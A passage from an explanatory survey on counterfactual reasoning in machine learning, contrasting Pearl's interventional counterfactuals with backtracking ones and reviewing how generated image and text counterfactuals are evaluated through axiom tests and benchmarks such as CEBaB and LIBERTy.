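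The two methods give the same answer when nothing else in the model causes the antecedent variable. For "had X been 2", both give Y = 3. They can therefore give the same answer for "had this person been older" but different answers for "had this person's hair been greyer", because only backtracking would also make the person older.

Pearl's method and backtracking can give opposite answers. In an example from Pearl that von Kügelgen and colleagues use, a court orders an execution, a captain signals, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. Under Pearl's method, if the first rifleman had not shot, the prisoner would still have died, because the second rifleman would have fired. Under backtracking, if the first rifleman had not shot, it would be because the court had given no order, so the prisoner would have lived. Psychologists have found that people use both readings. According to research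 that von Kügelgen and colleagues cite, people are more likely to backtrack when asked about a counterfactual's causes than when asked about its effects.

### Backtracking with deep networks

Kladny and colleagues apply this definition to deep structural causal models. Their method, DeepBC, recovers the noise u behind an image and its attributes, then finds the noise u′ that minimises

Σ_i w_i ‖u′_i − u_i‖²

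while making the antecedent true, and runs the unchanged networks on u′. The weights w_i say how strongly each noise term resists change. A second version of the method samples from the possible answers instead of returning the most likely one.

In one dataset of handwritten digits, thicker strokes are brighter. To show what an image would have looked like with a higher brightness, DeepBC made the strokes both brighter and thicker. An intervention made them brighter at the same thickness, which produced digits unlike those in the data. For a change in thickness, which causes brightness, the two methods gave the same answer.

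They also asked what a photograph of an elderly woman would have looked like if she had had a beard. A version of DeepBC that changes as few noise terms as possible made her a man, kept her age, and increased her baldness, because older men in the model are often bald. The resulting picture is consistent with the model's laws, but it shows a different unit because the noise has changed. Backtracking therefore can't meet the requirement that an edit show the same individual.

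Many latent edits nevertheless fit backtracking better than they fit Pearl's account. When a researcher shifts a code and decodes it, only the decoder's input changes. If the code plays the role of the noise, the edit changes the background conditions and leaves the laws unchanged. To count as a backtracking counterfactual, the new code must also be a plausible alternative for the same unit, as judged by a stated distance measure.

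Directions found by comparing groups can meet this condition. We saw that an edit based on average differences makes a person one unit older for each unit of greyness it adds. That is wrong for someone who dyes their hair, but right for backtracking. When changes in noise are compared in standard deviations, the smallest one that adds a unit of greyness raises age by one unit and the hair's own noise by 0.5. In linear models with normal noise, the two methods always agree, and we can compute the answer from the variables' covariances, without the causal graph.

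This doesn't hold in general. When Kladny and colleagues trained their system on the digits with the arrow between thickness and brightness reversed, its answers changed. DeepBC also assumes that the mechanisms are invertible, and they acknowledge that the true ones may not be. The researcher also has to choose the backtracking conditional, because data can't supply it.

Overwriting an activation inside a network fits Pearl's account instead, because it replaces one of the network's equations. A backtracking counterfactual would look for another input that produces the edited activation. For the photograph (5, 4), where the network computes h = 9, the nearest photograph with h = 13 is (7, 6). If no input produces the edited activation, as with most steering of language models, the backtracking question has no answer.

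### How freely should we use the word?

*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) uses "counterfactual reasoning" to mean changing chosen attributes while holding all other factors constant. Its opening example is a study in which academics judged identical CVs from "John" and "Jennifer" and favoured John. Like swapping the pronouns in a biography, changing the name on a CV tests how readers respond to the name, not what John's CV would have contained if he had been a woman.

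There is historical support for using "counterfactual" broadly. Lewis's theory is older than Pearl's, and philosophers have long recognised that the meaning of a counterfactual depends on context. In Willard Quine's example, one could say that if Caesar had commanded in Korea, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults. Lewis concluded that the speaker's purposes help to settle which is true. Von Kügelgen and colleagues likewise regard backtracking and interventional counterfactuals as suited to different tasks, and consider backtracking useful for diagnosis.

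The case for reserving the word "counterfactual" for the causal sense is that readers tend to draw causal conclusions from it. If a barometer had shown a lower reading, a storm would probably have been coming, but the barometer doesn't cause storms. *A Theory of Structural Determination* therefore requires causal counterfactuals to be non-backtracking. Backtracking answers also can't reveal the direction of causation. If X and Y always equal the same background factor, the backtracking answers are the same whether X causes Y, Y causes X or neither causes the other.

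Calling an edit a counterfactual in a very permissive sense also conveys almost no information, because nearly any edit is the smallest one under some distance. That seems a good reason to reserve the unqualified word "counterfactual" for Pearl's strict sense and to name the alternatives in full. Other researchers can check whether an edit is "a counterfactual explanation of this age classifier" or "a backtracking counterfactual under this distance". If an aged face is captioned only "counterfactual", readers may believe that the person would have looked like that.

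## How have generated counterfactuals been tested?

Researchers cannot compare a counterfactual generated from real data with the true one, because the true one was never observed. No camera recorded the same person at the same moment at a different age, and no diner wrote the review they would have written had the food been worse. Researchers instead check their results against rules that every causal model obeys, simulations that can produce the true answer, or texts that people have rewritten by hand.

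### Composition, reversibility and effectiveness

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, treat a counterfactual system as a black box. It takes an image x, its attributes a and the new attributes a*, and returns an image f(x, a, a*). They start from three properties that Galles and Pearl proved for all causal models, and turn each into a measurement:

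- Composition: setting the attributes to the values they already have should change nothing, so f(x, a, a) = x. The score is the distance between the original and the output, sometimes after several repetitions.
- Reversibility: changing the attributes and then changing them back should restore the original, so f(f(x, a, a*), a*, a) = x. The score is again a distance. This test assumes that the image and its attributes determine the noise, which Monteiro and colleagues say is hard to establish in most real settings.
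- Effectiveness: the output should have the requested attributes. The score compares a* with the attributes that a classifier or other program reads from the output.

They tried the tests on coloured handwritten digits and included two deliberately bad systems. One returned its input unchanged, so it had perfect composition and reversibility but showed the requested digit only 10.5% of the time. The other ignored its input and drew a new image with the requested attributes. A classifier recognised the requested digit in 97% of this system's images, but the system's composition error was 19.0.

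A variational autoencoder (VAE), a common type of paired encoder and decoder, scored 98.7% and 6.0 on the same tests. After ten rounds of edits that should have left the image unchanged, its composition error rose to 17.4, close to that of the system that ignored its input. The VAE had therefore lost almost everything particular to the original image.

Improving one score can worsen another. Monteiro and colleagues tested a network with 42 latent variables on celebrity faces. When they kept all 42 values that the network had inferred from the photograph, the composition error for smile edits was 3.7 and the effectiveness score was 0.85 out of 1. When they kept only 8 of these values, effectiveness rose to 0.93, but the composition error rose to 20.9.

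### Perfect scores with the wrong answer

The three properties hold in all causal models, including wrong ones. A system that passes the tests behaves like some causal model, but perhaps not like the one that produced the photograph.

We can see this in the two-number image (A + H, A − H), where A is age, H is greyness and H = 0.5A + U. The observed image is (5, −1), with A = 2, and the true counterfactual for A = 4 is (8, 0). Here are the scores of five systems, with distances calculated by adding up the differences in the two numbers:

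| System | Image for A = 4 | Composition error | Reversibility error | Error in age | Distance from (8, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct model | (8, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps greyness fixed | (7, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reverses the noise above A = 3 | (4, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Returns its input | (5, −1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Gives everyone average noise | (6, 2) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

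The system that reverses the noise has perfect scores, yet its image is twice as far from the truth as the original photograph.

Measuring greyness as well would identify which systems are wrong only if we already knew how grey this person would have been. Monteiro and colleagues avoid needing to know this by changing one attribute at a time and holding the others fixed. Under that protocol, (7, 1) is the correct image because the antecedent includes the person's actual greyness. The test therefore measures whether a system can draw the requested attributes, but not whether the person would have had them.

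Vishnubhatla and colleagues prove a related result. If two systems compute the new attributes in the same way and both draw them exactly, no score based on the attributes of the finished images can distinguish the systems, even if one preserves the person's face and the other replaces it. Real systems differ in effectiveness only because they make different fractions of the requested change.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a stricter composition test, in which a series of edits must give the same image as a single edit to the same final values. This would catch a system whose result depends on the intermediate edits. The system that reverses the noise would still pass, because it carries the same noise value through every step.

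*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) describes the three scores as inconclusive unless one system beats the others on all of them. Even a system that does so may not have the correct model. A system that reverses the noise could score higher on all three than one with the correct model if its decoder were sharp and the other's were slightly blurry.

### Benchmarks for edited images

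*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) compared deep structural causal models on handwritten digits (MorphoMNIST), celebrity faces (CelebA) and brain scans from an Alzheimer's study (ADNI). The models generated images with a VAE, a hierarchical VAE (HVAE, which has several layers of codes) or a GAN. The table gives some of the results. Those for faces come from the larger of two causal graphs, which relates age, gender, beards and baldness. Composition error measures visual difference using a vision network's activations, and F1 is a classification score with a maximum of 1.

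| Test | VAE | HVAE | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: composition error | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.049 |
| Digits: requested digit recognised | 77.5% | 97.2% | 45.1% |
| Faces: composition error | 0.282 | 0.122 | 0.276 |
| Faces: F1 for age after an age edit | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Faces: F1 for baldness after a baldness edit | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Brain scans: composition error | 0.306 | 0.101 | 0.268 |
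| Brain scans: error in ventricle volume after an edit to it | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

The HVAE did best on most tests. But on faces it at first ignored the requested attributes, so Melistas and colleagues trained it further using classifiers. Classifiers also score effectiveness, so some of its lead on that measure may come from learning what classifiers respond to.

Scores for baldness were much lower after edits to age (about 0.02 for all three models) or to beards (about 0.05). Melistas and colleagues attribute the low scores to the small number of bald people in the training data. The scores don't show whether the models generated the hair wrongly or the classifier mislabeled it.

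The benchmark also measures realism and how much an edit changes beyond what was requested, but it leaves out reversibility on the grounds that some edits cannot be undone. None of its scores uses a true counterfactual, which is a missed opportunity for the digits because Pawlowski and colleagues had already shown how to compute one when the rule linking thickness to brightness is known.

*Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) later extended testing from flat images to whole brains. It tested six models on changing the volume of one brain region at a time, and used a segmentation program to measure the results. When no change was requested, the HVAE reproduced scans almost perfectly, even after ten rounds. A plain VAE produced blurry scans but made the requested changes most accurately, with average errors of 0.016 to 0.041 on a scale from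 −1 to 1, compared with 0.046 to 0.082 for the HVAE.

All six models also changed regions they should have left alone. For four of the seven regions, the volume was less accurate when the model had to preserve it than when it had to change it. Sun and colleagues count these changes as errors because their antecedent holds the other regions fixed. If the antecedent were only "had the frontal lobe been larger", some of the changes might be correct, since all the regions share the space inside one skull.

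Researchers still rely on the axiom tests. In September 2026, *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* scored its images on composition, reversibility, effectiveness and realism. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* omits composition on the grounds that the test is ill-defined for diffusion models that use guidance. Some papers leave out composition and others leave out reversibility, which makes systems hard to compare across papers.

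### Simulations with a known answer

A simulator can run the same case twice with the same noise, so it can produce the true counterfactual. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) does this with CARLA, a driving simulator. Each of its 186 cases involves a camera car and another vehicle, such as one waiting in a side street. CARLA runs the original scene, then reruns it with the camera car following the same path at different times while everything else replays identically. The video from the second run is the true counterfactual. A third run, used as a reference, leaves out the event involving the other vehicle.

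The other vehicle follows a fixed script and doesn't react to the car. The second video therefore shows what the camera would have recorded if the car had moved differently and the other vehicle had moved as before. A real driver might have braked in response, so this counterfactual is narrower than one in which the other vehicle can react.

Some simulated datasets lack paired answers. *Generative Flows for Potential Outcomes and Counterfactuals* (2025) uses several standard benchmarks that give each unit's expected outcome with and without a treatment, but it points out that testing individual counterfactuals also requires the two outcomes to share the same noise. Otherwise, a test can't distinguish between models that pair outcomes differently, as in the two-coin example. For images, the paper uses the same digit at low and high brightness.

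A single error score can mislead even when the true image is available. *Learning Causal Structure from Pixels through Active Interventions* (2026) warns that the error over a whole image mixes poor reconstruction with mistakes about an intervention's effects. Hair may take up few of a photograph's pixels, so a sharp picture with the wrong hair colour can score better than a blurry one with the right colour. The paper calls for separate checks that the target changed, that its effects followed, and that everything else stayed the same.

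*To do($x$) or not to do($x$)* (2026) ran checks of this kind on handwritten digits from four known causal structures, training three types of generator on each. The type that used the causal graph changed the effects of the edited variable and preserved its causes. A second type changed only the edited variable, so its effects were wrong. A third treated relations between variables as undirected and changed the causes too.

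Simulations can show that a method works when its assumptions hold, but the designer of the simulation decides whether they do. If noise always raises brightness in the simulated digits, for example, a method that assumes monotonicity will do well. We can infer little from this about how the method will do on faces, unless noise affects hair and skin in that way too.

### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

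For text, *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) used counterfactuals written by people. Starting from 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews, paid workers rewrote each review to make one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned, while keeping everything else constant. The final collection has 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers then rated each aspect of every text, and five gave each text an overall rating from one to five stars.

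In 99% of the rewrites, a majority of raters agreed that the aspect had the intended value. Changing the description of the food from negative to positive raised the overall rating by 1.84 stars on average, while the same change for noise raised it by 0.72.

Abraham and colleagues used the pairs to test methods that explain a classifier by estimating how much each concept affects its output. Suppose a classifier's probabilities for negative and positive are (0.2, 0.8) on the original review and (0.7, 0.3) on the rewritten one. The effect of the change is (0.5, −0.5). An estimate of (0.3, −0.3) has the right direction but is too small.

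The simplest baseline replaces the rewrite with another diner's review that has the desired aspect ratings. The table compares this baseline with several other methods on a version of BERT trained to predict star ratings. Lower scores are better in every column.

| Method | Error in direction | Error in size | Overall distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another diner's review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner: a regression on the aspect ratings | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
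| INLP: repeated linear erasure of the concept | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM: a second network trained to forget the concept | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV: sensitivity along a concept direction | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

The baseline was the best at estimating the size of an effect and nearly the best at estimating its direction. Abraham and colleagues conclude that most of the methods can't beat it. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the baseline and S-Learner use the new value of the changed aspect and predicted ratings for the other aspects, while INLP and CausaLM can only estimate the effect of removing a concept. Their estimates are therefore the same whether the food became better or worse.

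### Is a rewrite a counterfactual of the original?

The true counterfactual is the review that the same diner would have written after the same visit with, say, worse food. It depends on the diner's standards, mood and writing habits, which are part of the noise. A worker has to guess these from one short text, and the worker's own habits also affect the rewrite, so the result is an estimate of the true counterfactual.

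In 176 cases, two rewrites have the same original and the same goal, though the diner would have written at most one of them. Most of these pairs received overall ratings no more than one star apart, so the choice of wording usually matters little for the rating, but it can matter for a single review. One diner described the place as a hotel restaurant. A worker who had to make the review negative about noise changed this to "an extremely loud restaurant", which also removed the remark about the hotel. The overall rating fell from three stars to one, and we can't tell how much of the fall came from the noise.

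The instruction to keep everything else constant also makes the antecedent a joint one, because it changes the food and holds the rest of the review fixed. Bad food might have made the diner less forgiving of a slow waiter, but the worker had to leave what the review said about the service unchanged. Ageing a face without changing its hair involves the same choice.

Anyone can still run the classifier on both texts and compute the exact difference in its output, whoever wrote the second text. It is unclear whether that difference is the effect of worse food or of one worker's way of describing it.

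### Texts written from a causal model

Toker and colleagues' benchmark, LIBERTy, replaces the human writer with an explicit SCM. Its three datasets are interviews with nurses about the risk of workplace violence, forum posts about medical symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants. Each SCM has at least eight concepts, such as age, education and work experience.

The SCM draws values for the concepts, and the language model GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from those values, a short description of the author and a template based on a real statement. To make the counterfactual, Toker and colleagues change one concept, recompute everything that depends on it with the original noise, and have GPT-4o write a new statement with the same author description and template. They turn off GPT-4o's random sampling, so they know all the noise and don't have to infer any of it. This gave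 3,247 pairs of texts, with each text about 300 to 350 words long.

These are counterfactuals in the strict sense, but for an artificial world in which GPT-4o writes the texts. If changing an applicant's education also leads GPT-4o to rephrase a sentence about hobbies, the new sentence belongs in the counterfactual, although a human applicant might have left it unchanged. Human annotators found the texts fluent and judged that the paired versions differed in only one concept. These results are reassuring about GPT-4o's writing, but differing in only one concept is an odd standard for the causal model, where changing one concept can change several others.

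Toker and colleagues used the pairs to test explanation methods on five classifiers. The best method searched for a similar text with the desired concept value, measuring similarity using a network trained on the same prediction task. Its average error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect, and it correctly ranked two changes by the size of their effect on an output 74% of the time. Asking a language model to rewrite the text gave an error of 0.55 and the correct ranking only 49% of the time.

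On CEBaB, by contrast, rewriting by a language model had beaten the search for similar texts. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models edit short reviews much as people do, so methods that imitate human editing score well on a benchmark made of human edits. This seems plausible, but LIBERTy is biased towards the search, because the similar texts come from the same SCM and GPT-4o prompts as the true counterfactuals. The search wouldn't have this advantage with texts by real applicants. The benchmarks also differ in more than the source of their counterfactuals, since LIBERTy's texts are longer and its causal graphs more complex.

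The pairs also show how strongly each classifier's predictions respond to a concept. In the nurse interviews, changing age has a true effect of 1.15 on the outcome, measured by adding up the changes in the probabilities. The predictions of a small model trained on the data changed by 1.05, and GPT-4o's changed by 0.30. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's developers trained it to be less sensitive to demographic traits. However, GPT-4o had not been trained on these interviews, so there was no reason to expect it to reproduce their invented relations. Changing race shifted its predictions by 0.72, more than the true effect of 0.48.

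### Choosing a test

The right benchmark depends on the question. Human rewrites are a natural reference for learning how a classifier responds when somebody edits a review, and it doesn't matter that the original diner might have written something else. We need a causal model of an applicant to learn how a change in their life would alter both their statement and the classifier's output. LIBERTy includes such a model, but its results apply to real applicants only if its equations also describe them.

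Researchers can usually run only the axiom tests on a real photograph or brain scan, and these tests can rule out a system but can't confirm that its counterfactuals are right. Repeated observations of the same person could add some evidence. Sun and colleagues' main dataset has 4,578 scans of 1,511 people, or about three each. Researchers could use a system to age a person's first scan and compare the result with a later one. The later scan wouldn't be an exact counterfactual, because illness and treatment also change the brain, but a system that reversed people's noise as they aged would probably match the later scans poorly.
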